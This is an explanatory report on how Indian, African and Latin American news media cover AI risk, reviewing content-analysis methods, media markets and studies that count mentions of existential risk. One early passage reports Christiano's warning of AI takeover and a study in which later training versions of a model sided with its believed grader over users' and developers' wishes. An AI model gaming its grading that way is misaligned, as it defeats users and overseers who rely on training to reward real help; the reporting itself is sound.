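# AI risk in the news media of India, Africa and Latin America

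## What the subject is and how news coverage is studied

The common account of how news organisations in India, Africa and Latin America cover artificial intelligence (AI) is plausible, but much of it rests on impression. According to this account, they present AI in one of three ways: as an opportunity for national development, as a threat to jobs, or as a new dependence on foreign companies and states. The idea that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity is also said to come from abroad, with local outlets printing it mostly as wire copy (stories bought from news agencies such as Reuters or Agence France-Presse (AFP)) and their own reporters seldom taking it up. Researchers have examined newspapers in a few of these countries closely but have paid far less attention to television, radio and messaging apps.

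The accuracy of this coverage matters for international rule-making. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, but rules on those systems would reach well beyond the two countries. An agreement might, for instance, restrict the sale of advanced chips or open data centres to inspection. Governments elsewhere would need reasons to join. Citizens who know the danger only as a dispute among Californians might see such rules as someone else's project, or as a way to keep poorer countries behind. But people who have never read about human extinction may still want strict rules because they fear fraud or unemployment. How these views affect legitimacy, meaning an institution's right to make rules and people's acceptance of that right, depends first on what the coverage contains.

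### Catastrophic risk and frontier AI

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or human extinction. A deepfake (realistic audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show an event that never happened) can damage an election, and automation can eliminate call-centre jobs, but neither harm meets this definition. Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from such harms, so a study that groups them with catastrophic risk under "AI risk" cannot show whether a newspaper covers catastrophe.

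Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a 2023 article about "the most advanced AI" refers to systems that are now far out of date. Frontier-risk governance covers the laws, agreements and institutions meant to prevent severe harm from frontier models.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work as agents, programs that carry out long jobs with little supervision. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours. Methods for controlling such systems have not kept pace. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026)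 reported a lecture in Toronto at which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) found something similar in an OpenAI model. When the wishes of users or developers conflicted with what the model believed its grader wanted, versions from later in one training run sided more with the grader. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Other researchers put the odds of disaster much lower.

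### How researchers study coverage

A frame is the angle a news story takes on its subject, meaning what the journalist selects as the problem, the cause and the remedy. Suppose an American company announces a data centre outside Nairobi. One reporter writes about investment and faster public services, which is a development frame. Another asks who will own the data and who will pay for the electricity, which is a dependency frame. Both stories may be entirely accurate, but because the reporters selected different issues, people who read only one story come away with different ideas of what the government should do, depending on which one they read.

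Agenda setting is a separate effect that concerns which issues people think are important, rather than what they think about them. In the founding study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that the voters' ranking closely matched the prominence of those issues in the news. Similarly, a newspaper that runs deepfake stories throughout an election could lead its readers to name deepfakes first when a pollster asks about the dangers of AI. Such a match does not prove that coverage influenced readers, since editors also choose stories that interest their readers.

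Some studies look beyond individual news stories to the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared public picture of the future that a technology should or will bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw nuclear power as a dangerous force that the state had to contain, while South Korean officials saw it as a means of national development. AI can likewise be seen as a danger in one country and as a way to catch up in another.

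Researchers measure news coverage using content analysis, the systematic coding of texts to count what they contain. When people do the coding, they work from a list of written questions. Two students might each read the same 100 articles and answer, for each article, "Does this text mention that AI could cause human extinction?" The researcher then checks inter-coder reliability, the degree to which coders working separately give the same answers.

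Simple percentages mislead here when the thing sought is rare. Say each student marks four articles of the 100, and only two articles appear on both lists. They agree on 96 articles, which sounds excellent, but two people who each handed out four marks at random would agree on about 92. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of articles on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. Researchers usually hope for about 0.8 and distrust values below about 0.67. If a study finds few mentions of catastrophe and reports only a high percentage of agreement, it has not shown that its coders could recognise such a mention.

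Software lets researchers cover far more text. The crudest method is a word search, but a search for "extinction" picks up articles on tigers and dying languages and misses a column about "the end of humanity". Topic models are software that sorts texts into groups by the words they share, without a list of topics in advance. From an Indian business daily, a topic model might produce one group in which "startup", "crore" and "Bengaluru" are frequent and another with "Altman", "letter" and "extinction". The researcher then names each group. This method is good at finding what a newspaper writes about but poor at finding its attitude, because a columnist who mocks the fear of extinction uses much the same words as one who shares it. Many researchers now use large language models, the software behind chatbots, to code articles. These handle synonyms and multiple languages better, but the researcher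 still needs a sample coded by people to measure how often the model is wrong.

The choice of articles can affect the result as much as the method of counting. If a collection has 1,000 articles containing the words "artificial intelligence" and 20 of them mention catastrophe, the share is 2%. If only the 400 articles mainly about AI are counted, and all 20 are among them, the share is 5%. The dates covered also matter, because most of the published collections from these regions end in 2024 or earlier, before much of the progress described above.

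### The news environments

A count of newspaper articles also misses what people learn elsewhere, which is a great deal in all three regions. Kenya has unusually good figures on this. For the *State of Media 2025 Report* (2026), interviewers spoke face to face with 3,774 people aged 15 and over across all 47 counties in April 2026. Only 13% read newspapers in a typical week, and 55% visited no news website on a typical day. Social media is now the main news source for 39%, ahead of television, according to *MCK poll*, Radio Generation's article on the Media Council of Kenya's survey results. WhatsApp is a particularly influential channel for political information and rumour, according to the Reuters Institute's *Kenya* page. Researchers cannot easily collect what people forward in private groups, so a large part of what Kenyans read about AI may never enter any corpus.

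The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, publishes the annual Digital News Report, an online survey that covered 48 markets in 2026. According to its *India* page, 58% of the Indian sample rely on YouTube for news and 44% on television. Television has declined more in Mexico, where 34% watch television news weekly, nearly half the level of 2017, and 66% get news from social media, according to the institute's *Mexico* page. About half of Argentines still watch television news, according to its *Argentina* page. In Brazil, researchers at Cetic.br surveyed 5,250 internet users aged 16 and over. NIC.br reported that 60% look for information in messaging apps every day, 58% turn to radio and television, and 34% to newspapers and magazines in print or online. People have also begun to get news from chatbots, including 9% of the Argentine sample each week and 13% of the Brazilian one.

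Language divides the news audience differently in each region. India has 780 languages by the Reuters Institute's count, and The Wire, an Indian news site, says local-language outlets dominate the country's media. English-language dailies are the easiest Indian newspapers for foreign researchers to search, but they reach a small part of the population. Africa's newsrooms work in English, French, Arabic, Portuguese, Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and many other languages. In Latin America, a Spanish-language story from Buenos Aires can be read in Mexico City without translation, and some outlets serve readers in several countries. Infobae, an Argentine site, produces a daily news podcast for Mexico, and Spain's *El País* sells subscriptions there. Brazil is outside this shared market because its outlets publish in Portuguese.

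A few owners hold much of the media market in several of these countries. *New Report Mapping Brazil's Media Landscape Published* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) put Grupo Globo's share of both media revenue and audience in Brazil at a third. Televisa and TV Azteca dominate commercial television in Mexico, and State Media Monitor classes most of the country's federal public media as state-controlled in practice. The Reuters Institute noted in 2025 that conglomerates such as Grupo Clarín and Grupo América own most of the large Argentine outlets. Rostam Aziz, a Tanzanian businessman with ties to Tanzania's ruling party, took over Kenya's Nation Media Group, the largest media house in East Africa, in 2026. He has promised to protect its editorial independence. Owners may also have a direct stake in AI. For example, the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate that builds data centres,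 took control of the broadcaster NDTV in 2022.

Governments have power over many newsrooms through advertising. The Media and Journalism Research Center judges that Brazilian media effectively cannot do without state advertising and other public finance. In Kenya the state reportedly owes media companies KSh 866 million (about US$6.7 million) for advertisements, and some press-freedom observers suspect that officials delay payment to punish critical coverage. Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina falls 11 places in World Press Freedom Index* quotes a similar complaint about pressure through public and private advertising there. Dependence on state advertising gives editors a reason to cover a ministry's AI plans favorably. The advertising figures don't show whether they do so, which is a question for the content analyses.

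Newsrooms are also short of money and people. The *Mail & Guardian*, a South African weekly, said it was cutting 12 of its 25 permanent staff, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026) page. Seven in ten Argentine reporters earn less than the poverty line for a family of four. In Brazil, 122 print outlets have closed since 2023, though the number of online outlets grew in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Brazil* page. An editor in such a newsroom can rarely spare a reporter to follow AI research, and a ready-made agency story costs little. Domestic news agencies have also suffered. Argentina's government closed Télam, the state news agency, in 2024. In March 2026, police in Delhi sealed the office of United News of India, one of the country's oldest agencies, after a court upheld the loss of its premises.

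Part of the new money comes from companies that build AI. Google is to set up a support package of R688 million (about US$40 million) for South African media after a Competition Commission inquiry. *Folha de S. Paulo*, a leading Brazilian daily, sued OpenAI in 2025 and dropped the case in May 2026, when OpenAI agreed to license the newspaper's journalism for ChatGPT. Such deals give publishers a commercial interest in the firms their reporters cover, but they do not by themselves show that coverage has softened.

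The six countries differ widely in how much people trust the news and how freely journalists can work. The figures below come from the Reuters Institute's country pages for 2026, which also give each country's rank in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

| Country | Trust most news (change in points) | Press freedom rank, of 180 | Survey sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 39% (−4) | 157 | Mainly English-speaking internet users |
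| Kenya | 68% (+3) | 106 | Mainly English-speaking internet users aged 18–50 |
| South Africa | 50% (−5) | 21 | English-speaking internet users |
| Brazil | 36% (−6) | 52 | Online, with national quotas |
| Mexico | 31% (−5) | 122 | Online, with national quotas |
| Argentina | 26% (−6) | 98 | Online, with national quotas |

The other columns support only limited conclusions because of the sampling problems shown in the last column. The Kenyan and South African respondents are richer, younger, more urban and better educated than their countries' populations, and the Indian sample underrepresents people who rely on television and print. The 42-point gap between Kenya and Argentina therefore partly reflects differences in who answered the survey.

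Writers often call these countries the "Global South". The name is geographically imprecise, since India and Mexico lie north of the equator and Australia, which the term excludes, lies south of it. Some use it to express a shared history of colonial rule and a shared interest in changing who makes international rules. Others object that it hides the differences between a large power such as India and a small, indebted state, and that governments use it to speak for people they do not represent. The term is also too broad for studying news coverage. Africa has more than fifty countries, and a finding about English-language dailies in Nairobi does not necessarily apply to Hausa radio in northern Nigeria or the French-language press of Dakar.

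## How much news mentions catastrophic AI risk

The most detailed count is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos of Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam. They collected English-language news from 27 countries and found existential risk in 7.24% of the articles that reported some harm from AI, and in less than 3% of all the AI articles they collected. News of catastrophe is therefore scarce in Europe and the United States too, and the differences between regions are small compared with the uncertainty in the numbers.

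### The 27-country count

The authors searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news around the world, for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They got 1.2 million links. They kept only those from established national news outlets whose political leaning a rating website had assessed, which left 163,314. Their software could retrieve the text of only 42,853 of these articles (26%), because the rest were behind paywalls and sign-up pages or had disappeared.

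GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, did most of the coding. It picked out the articles that described any effect of AI, wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect, and assigned each summary to one category. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. To check the categories, two of the researchers coded 1,060 summaries by hand. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a reliability measure) of 0.97.

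They defined existential risk as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation due to AI. Their examples include loss of control that leads to nuclear war, and AI systems whose aims conflict with human interests. This is close to catastrophic risk in the strict sense, though it leaves out mass death from biological weapons built with AI's help. If an article warned that a chatbot could help someone build such a weapon, its summary was classified under "content safety", along with hate speech and sexual images.

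Economic harm, including job losses, appeared in about 25% of the 16,312 articles, more than three times the share that mentioned existential risk. Privacy appeared in about 14%. Environmental harm, at 1.9%, was the only one of the six main categories that appeared less often than existential risk.

Europe and the Middle East had the highest shares of existential risk, at 9.0% each, and North America had 6.7%. Africa had the lowest share of the six regions, so its figure was below 6.7%. The paper shows the African and Asian shares only in a chart, without numbers. A ranking in the paper's discussion implies that Asia's share was below 6.2%, but this is weak evidence because the ranking contradicts the paper's own European figures. The sample includes no Latin American countries. The only evidence for Brazil, Mexico and Argentina comes from studies of those countries' own newspapers.

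Africa's last place may reflect a difference of only a few articles. The African sample consists of 1,693 AI articles from Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Uganda, and more than half are Nigerian. If African outlets reported harm as often as outlets did overall, in 38% of AI articles, there would be about 645 African articles on harm. If 6.0% of those mentioned existential risk, there would be 39 such articles, and four more would be enough to match North America. The Asian figure is also a poor guide to India, which supplied just under half of the Asian articles. The rest came from countries including Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines and Russia.

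Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. This gap is almost the same as the one between Europe and North America. Among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, the share was 23.1%. A region's figure therefore depends partly on which outlets' articles the software retrieved.

### What the percentages mean in articles

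About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk (7.24% of 16,312). That is 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles, or about one in 36.

Both percentages are based on the model's labels, without correction for errors. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own coding, its precision for existential risk was 0.75, meaning that 75% of the summaries it flagged belonged in the category. Its recall was 0.95, meaning that it flagged 95% of the summaries that belonged there. The hand-coded sample contained 38 existential summaries, so these values imply that GPT-4o flagged 48 summaries, 36 of them correctly, and missed two.

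The correction takes two steps. If only three-quarters of the 1,180 flagged articles belong in the category, 885 are genuine. If those 885 are 95% of all the genuine ones, the total is 885 divided by 0.95:

1,180 × 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 930

That lowers the share from 7.24% to 5.7% of articles on harm, and from 2.8% to 2.2% of all AI articles. The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 48 summaries. Given sampling error, the precision could be anywhere between about 0.61 and 0.85, which puts the corrected share of articles on harm between 4.6% and 6.5%. The correction is also approximate because these errors were measured on summaries, while the 7.24% counts articles, and an article may have several summaries.

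False alarms also make regions look more alike than they are. In the test, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 summaries that did not concern existential risk, or about 1.2%. If 5% of summaries in one region and 1% in another truly concerned it, the model would flag about 5.9% and 2.1%, assuming the same error rates in both regions. The fivefold difference would shrink to less than threefold. Africa's true share could therefore be further below Europe's than the published figures suggest, although nobody has measured the model's errors by region.

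The two coders judged that 97 of their 1,060 summaries described no real harm, and GPT-4o recognised only five of those. The 16,312 articles "reporting harm" must therefore include some that report none, which makes the 7.24% figure slightly too low. The printed instructions to the model also define "existential_threats" as inequality in access to AI, using wording from another category. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If GPT-4o did receive that definition, it seems to have followed the category's name instead, since its labels closely matched the human ones, but the wrong definition might explain some of its false positives.

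Even with these corrections, catastrophe was a minor theme in English-language AI news between 2022 and 2024. The paper calls it "small but not entirely insignificant".

### India and South Africa beside the United States and Britain

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team of Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same 34 months. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

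The table below gives the results for four of the six countries. The first row comes from the 27-country paper. That paper's article totals for the six countries add up to exactly 31,252, the number of articles collected for this comparison, so the two sets of figures can be combined. An article can mention several kinds of harm.

| | India | South Africa | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
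| AI articles collected | 4,957 | 484 | 18,399 | 4,846 |
| Articles reporting harm | 1,255 (25%) | 206 (43%) | 7,983 (43%) | 2,114 (44%) |
| News sites with such articles | 4 | 3 | 69 | 18 |
| **Share of harm articles that mention:** | | | | |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 28.9% | 44.7% | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 34.6% | 32.5% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 15.5% | 24.3% | 20.2% | 21.2% |
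| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 14.8% | 18.4% | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Misinformation | 16.4% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Privacy and security | 15.9% | 15.0% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8.2% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 10.9% |

The row on AI system safety comes nearest to catastrophic risk, but it covers AI that performs badly, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI systems might deserve rights, as well as AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm. A story about a hospital program that misreads scans therefore counts the same as one about human extinction. The study found both kinds of story in the American press, where left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction.

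In the earlier study, existential risk appeared in 6.7% of North American harm articles. The system-safety category covers 20.1% of American ones, so existential risk would make up roughly a third of the category at most, even if every such article fell into it. Some would fall elsewhere, because the MIT catalogue files the use of AI to build weapons under malicious actors. The system-safety row therefore cannot be used to count articles about catastrophic risk in any country.

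The row does show a difference between India and both the United States and Britain in general worry about how AI systems behave. India's 14.8% is well below the American and British figures, and with 1,255 articles the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Australia's figure is 14.4%, so the difference does not divide rich countries from poor ones. South Africa's 18.4% is based on 38 articles and could easily be 13% or 24%, so it cannot be distinguished from the American and British shares.

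The larger difference is in the second row, where only a quarter of Indian AI articles reported any harm, compared with more than two-fifths in the other three countries. Articles on system safety made up 3.8% of all AI articles in India, 7.9% in South Africa, 8.3% in Britain and 8.7% in the United States. The share on the Indian sites was less than half the American share, mainly because so many of the Indian articles mentioned no harm at all.

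The search terms may explain part of this, since they include "virtual reality" and "weapons system". On sites that publish many product reviews or defence stories, these terms would match articles that have little to do with the dangers of AI. Israel's share is even lower than India's, at 19%, but a single newspaper supplied most of Israel's harm articles.

The Indian and South African samples also draw too heavily on a few outlets to represent national coverage. The websites of *The Times of India* and the broadcaster NDTV supplied three-quarters of the Indian harm articles. *Daily Maverick*, a South African site known for investigative journalism, supplied 72% of the South African ones. Its interests may well explain why South Africa ranks first in the table for inequality and related harms. The paper suggests that this ranking reflects the importance of social justice in African countries,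 but the sample has too few outlets to distinguish a country's concerns from one newsroom's.

### Whether other regions are more complacent

Low numbers of warnings about AI outside the West might mean that journalists there underrate its dangers, or that they write less gloomily about most subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to separate these explanations using 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The Indian outlets were *The Times of India*, *Hindustan Times* and *The Hindu*. The sample has no African or Latin American outlets.

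A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" between January 2022 and September 2024 found 48,201 articles, but only 8,924 were mainly about AI. Some of the others were about Air India. The comparison group consisted of 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region.

The researchers asked two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and then give up to three keywords that summed it up. An article counted as cautionary if its keywords included a word such as "risk", "safety", "privacy", "fairness" or "trust". This category is much broader than catastrophic risk and could include a report on a bank that wins customers' trust by protecting their data.

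North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. Adjusting for whether each article's tone was positive, neutral or negative reduced the gap to 5.0 points. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when each newspaper was left out in turn. For India alone, the odds of a cautionary moral were about half the North American odds before the adjustment and about four-fifths after it.

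Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13–15% in the other regions. North American outlets were also more negative in the comparison articles, which were not about AI (41%, against 15–25% elsewhere). The gap in tone between Indian and North American outlets was about the same for both groups of articles, so the Indian outlets' more positive coverage of AI appears to reflect their general tone. The two Chinese outlets, *China Daily* and the *South China Morning Post*, were more favourable towards AI, relative to North American outlets, than their other articles would suggest.

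Adjusting for tone creates a serious problem. An article that warns about AI is usually negative because of the warning, so holding tone constant removes some of the caution that Piper and Pearman want to compare. The gap would therefore shrink a lot even if North American journalists were unusually worried about AI. The comparison articles avoid this problem only if the models judged their overall tone, but the published instructions ask how the story represents AI, which is an odd question to ask about an article on another subject. Piper and Pearman say that their analysis does not establish causes.

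The result still weakens the charge that journalists in India or the Middle East are unusually complacent about AI in particular. The reason for the mild tone may matter less for readers, because agenda setting depends on the coverage they see, and readers of a newspaper that reports everything mildly see fewer warnings about AI.

*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence*, an earlier study by Ittefaq, Zain and colleagues published in January 2025, compared frames and sentiment across 12 countries. According to Piper and Pearman, it also found that coverage was more negative in North America than in other regions. The study used topic models and word lists, and Allaham and colleagues group it with research that maps the general discussion of AI without concentrating on its risks. It therefore adds little on how often newspapers mention catastrophe.

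### Newer counts from 2025 and 2026

The academic samples above all end by October 2024. The newest figures come from CARMA, a company that analyses media coverage for communications departments. For *Hype, hope or harm?*, its analysts examined 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets, and judged 57% of the coverage optimistic. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that fear of losing human control grew during the year and became the leading reason for distrust in the coverage.

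That finding is some evidence against the idea that newspapers ignore loss of control. But "loss of control" can describe both catastrophic risks, such as a superintelligent system that nobody can switch off, and non-catastrophic ones, such as a bank letting software refuse loans without review.

CARMA also found that nearly 60% of European coverage portrayed the risks as having a medium or high impact, compared with about 40% in the Middle East and Africa. The European figure fits the 27-country count, in which Europe was also among the regions most concerned with existential risk. But the Middle East shared first place in that count, so we cannot tell from the combined figure how Africa alone would score. CARMA also groups the Americas together, which hides any difference between Brazilian and US newspapers.

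A follow-up, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), analysed 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets, covering January to June 2026. It found that optimistic coverage had fallen to 47%. Signals of trust in AI also fell, from 35% to 26%, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*. The two reports covered different sets of markets, which may explain some of the decline.

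Most of the extra criticism was about other dangers, with attention moving from loss of human oversight to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sanchis tracked 16 recurring narratives, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither was among the top four in the first half of 2026, which were AI as a source of productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an arms race between countries. General ethical concerns made up 32% of objections to AI, and job losses 13%. The list of objections has no separate entry for extinction or loss of control, so any such warnings must have been counted in another category or left out.

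More coverage of AI's dangers in 2026 thus did not necessarily mean more coverage of catastrophe. But CARMA's figures describe an article's main storyline or tone, so they cannot be compared with the 7.24%, which counts any mention. Another recent project, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Headlines show what editors chose to emphasise, but counting them would miss warnings that appear only in the body of an article.

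### English, paywalls and prominence

English-language samples distort the picture most where only a minority of people get their news in English. The four African countries in the 27-country count were all once under British rule. The sample has no articles in Hausa, Swahili, Amharic or Arabic, and nothing from Senegal, Mozambique or Egypt. In India, sampling only English-language articles misses the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali press.

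It is unclear whether the English figures are too high or too low for the country as a whole. A small newsroom may translate few stories about AI research, which would make them too high. But a popular Hindi channel might give more time to killer robots than *The Hindu* does, which would make them too low. A reliable answer would require applying the same coding in several languages, with speakers of each checking samples by hand.

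The search terms are also better at finding debates that resemble American ones. Allaham and colleagues took 31 of their keywords from *The New York Times* and nine more from reports in a database of AI failures. The search could miss a Kenyan article about a lending app that rejects borrowers by "algorithm", or a story that mentions a local system only by its brand name. Missing such articles would make catastrophe look like a larger part of the discussion than it is.

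Paywalls probably bias the figure in the opposite direction. Subscription newspapers tend to publish more long analysis and opinion, where a columnist has room to discuss extinction, while free sites rely more on short news items. If so, the retrieved 26% understates how often the press as a whole mentions catastrophe. Piper and Pearman avoided much of this problem by using Factiva, a commercial archive that licenses full texts, but this left them with only three Indian newspapers.

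The 7.24% is an average over January 2022 to October 2024, a period that began before the release of ChatGPT. The average doesn't show whether stories appeared steadily or in a burst after a prominent warning, though readers would probably notice a burst more. Nobody has yet repeated the 27-country count for 2025 or 2026.

Finally, a count of mentions gives every article the same weight. A phone review with one relevant sentence near the end adds as much to the 7.24% as a front-page investigation. The 27-country count leaves out page position, length and audience size, which would help show which articles were likely to influence people. It also counts a Reuters report on a Lagos news site as Nigerian coverage, just like an article written by a reporter in Lagos.

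## AI as national development in the Indian press

Several studies using different methods have found that Indian newspapers write about AI more hopefully than British or American ones. The hopeful stories concern economic growth, social progress and India's standing as a technology power. Most of these studies include no articles published after 2024. In September 2026, Indian editors, columnists and academics argued at length about whether AI could wipe out humanity, so the country's English-language outlets no longer leave that subject to foreign news agencies.

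### Comparisons with Britain, the United States and China

Wang, Downey and Yang, in *AI anxiety?* (2023), applied topic models to nine newspapers from Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022. They found both utopian and dystopian narratives about AI, as earlier researchers had for other technologies, and concluded that debates about AI tend to reflect each country's existing priorities, hopes and fears. That would explain why a newspaper in a country preoccupied with growth writes about AI and growth. The study period ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, so almost all the coverage is of older systems.

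*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (2025) brought the comparison into the chatbot era and added the United States. It combined topic modelling with content analysis, which deals better with the difference between hope and fear. The coding scheme came from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who had sorted stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

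| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: machines free people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: machines meet people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: machines turn on people |

British and American newspapers were more dystopian and emphasized lost jobs and misinformation. Chinese and Indian newspapers were more utopian and wrote about technological leadership, economic growth and social advancement.

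This result does not show how much Indian readers heard about catastrophic risk. Only one of the four fears, uprising, clearly covers it, and the fears that set the British and American papers apart were about work and false information. An Indian newspaper could be much more hopeful than an American one and still mention extinction just as often, because both rarely mention it.

It is also unclear why the coverage differs. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* links each country's coverage to its political and economic stakes in AI. That is plausible for India, which sells software services abroad and wants to move into higher-value work. But China and India also differ from Britain and the United States in many other ways, including income, growth rate and press freedom, and four countries are too few to separate these causes.

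General newspaper style is another possible explanation. Of the 3,167 Indian articles in Piper and Pearman's data that were mainly about AI, 56% came from *The Times of India*. The coefficients of their statistical model give an estimate for India alone of about four positive articles about AI for every negative one. The North American newspapers published about three positive articles for every four negative ones.

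| Estimated tone | India, AI articles | India, other articles | North America, AI articles | North America, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 58% | 65% | 24% | 29% |
| Neutral | 28% | 21% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative | 14% | 15% | 33% | 41% |

If anything, the Indian papers were slightly less positive about AI than about their other subjects. Caution was also common in their AI coverage. A second model implies that about 42% of Indian AI articles carried a cautionary moral, in the study's broad sense, compared with about 58% of North American ones.

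The vocabulary fits a development frame. Morals about development, prosperity, progress and competitiveness were more typical of the other regions than of North America, as were those about cooperation and community. Piper and Pearman pooled India with China and the Middle East for this comparison, so it does not show which of these words are especially typical of Indian newspapers.

### How the development frame arises

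Suppose a minister in New Delhi announces that start-ups will get cheap access to several thousand more AI chips. The ministry issues a press release in English and Hindi that presents this as another step in the nation's progress. A reporter who needs a reaction by evening calls an executive at an IT company, who welcomes the chips and asks for more. The story goes to the business desk, where the editor wants to know which companies will gain. The resulting article may be accurate in every sentence, but nobody involved had a reason to ask what the most capable systems might do if people lost control of them.

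The IndiaAI Mission is the central government's main AI programme. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (then about US$1.25 billion). It subsidises computing power, funds Indian AI models and start-ups, and pays for datasets and training courses. These activities give the press many events to report, each with a specific date and an Indian angle. The mission also has a "safe and trusted AI" component, so a reporter can list safety among its programmes without treating it as a problem that might limit the others.

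The government also gives the press a narrative of AI as national development. In July 2024 PIB, the central government's press office, issued a Hindi explainer that describes AI in India as developing gradually, with faster progress in recent years. It says that India did not lead AI research at first but has made significant progress since the start of the millennium. It also calls for attention to ethics, which it explains as inclusive development that protects cultural values and benefits every citizen. A journalist who followed this text closely would present unequal access to AI's benefits as the main danger.

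Business leaders interpret events for the public. In April 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, a topic page on the Indian news site ThePrint, listed a story on what the country's chief executives expect from AI. Nithin Kamath of the stockbroker Zerodha promised no AI layoffs, while Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho suggested that people look to other work such as caregiving. The subject was a threat to jobs, but employers explained how serious it was and what workers should do.

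Central and state governments in India also buy a lot of newspaper advertising, which could push coverage in the same direction. Researchers could test this by comparing coverage of the same announcement in newspapers that depend heavily on government advertising and in newspapers that do not.

The daily coverage draws on an idea of India as a technology power that is rooted more in software than in AI. An essay on Magzter, a digital newsstand, points out that enthusiasm for AI rose and collapsed several times in the United States over 50 years while India largely ignored it. Indians were building a software export industry and took little interest in the more ambitious goals of American AI researchers. If the essay is right, this history may help explain the balance of hopes and fears in Indian coverage. People who know AI as the next stage of a successful export industry would naturally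 ask who will sell it, and would be less likely to fear a machine that surpasses its makers, because that fear comes from a research tradition that India mostly skipped.

Policy Circle's *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India* calls hype a deliberate way of framing technology to push policies through and commit public money. It says that Indian policymakers have pledged resources without much proof that the technology works. It attributes the public's optimism to a postcolonial belief that science and technology are the main drivers of development. Its evidence is a survey in which Indians trusted AI far more than people elsewhere did. That trust could come from such a belief, but it could equally come from good experiences with digital payments or from having seen few failures.

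The comparative studies show that Indian coverage was hopeful, and official documents show that the government offers journalists a hopeful story. The claim that the government's story influenced the coverage is an inference, since newspapers might have chosen the same angle without any press release. Researchers could check it by comparing the wording of PIB texts with the articles published the next day, and by interviewing the reporters and editors.

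### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. Summits are well suited to coverage that frames AI as national development, because ministers, foreign leaders and company heads all arrive with announcements. The academic samples end before the summit, so they don't measure what share of Indian coverage of it went to safety or catastrophic risk.

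In the autumn, the columnist Ajay Kumar wrote in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) that India had hosted the summit successfully and was therefore well placed to lead international cooperation on AI. The appeal to national standing is familiar, but Kumar used it to argue for rules on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

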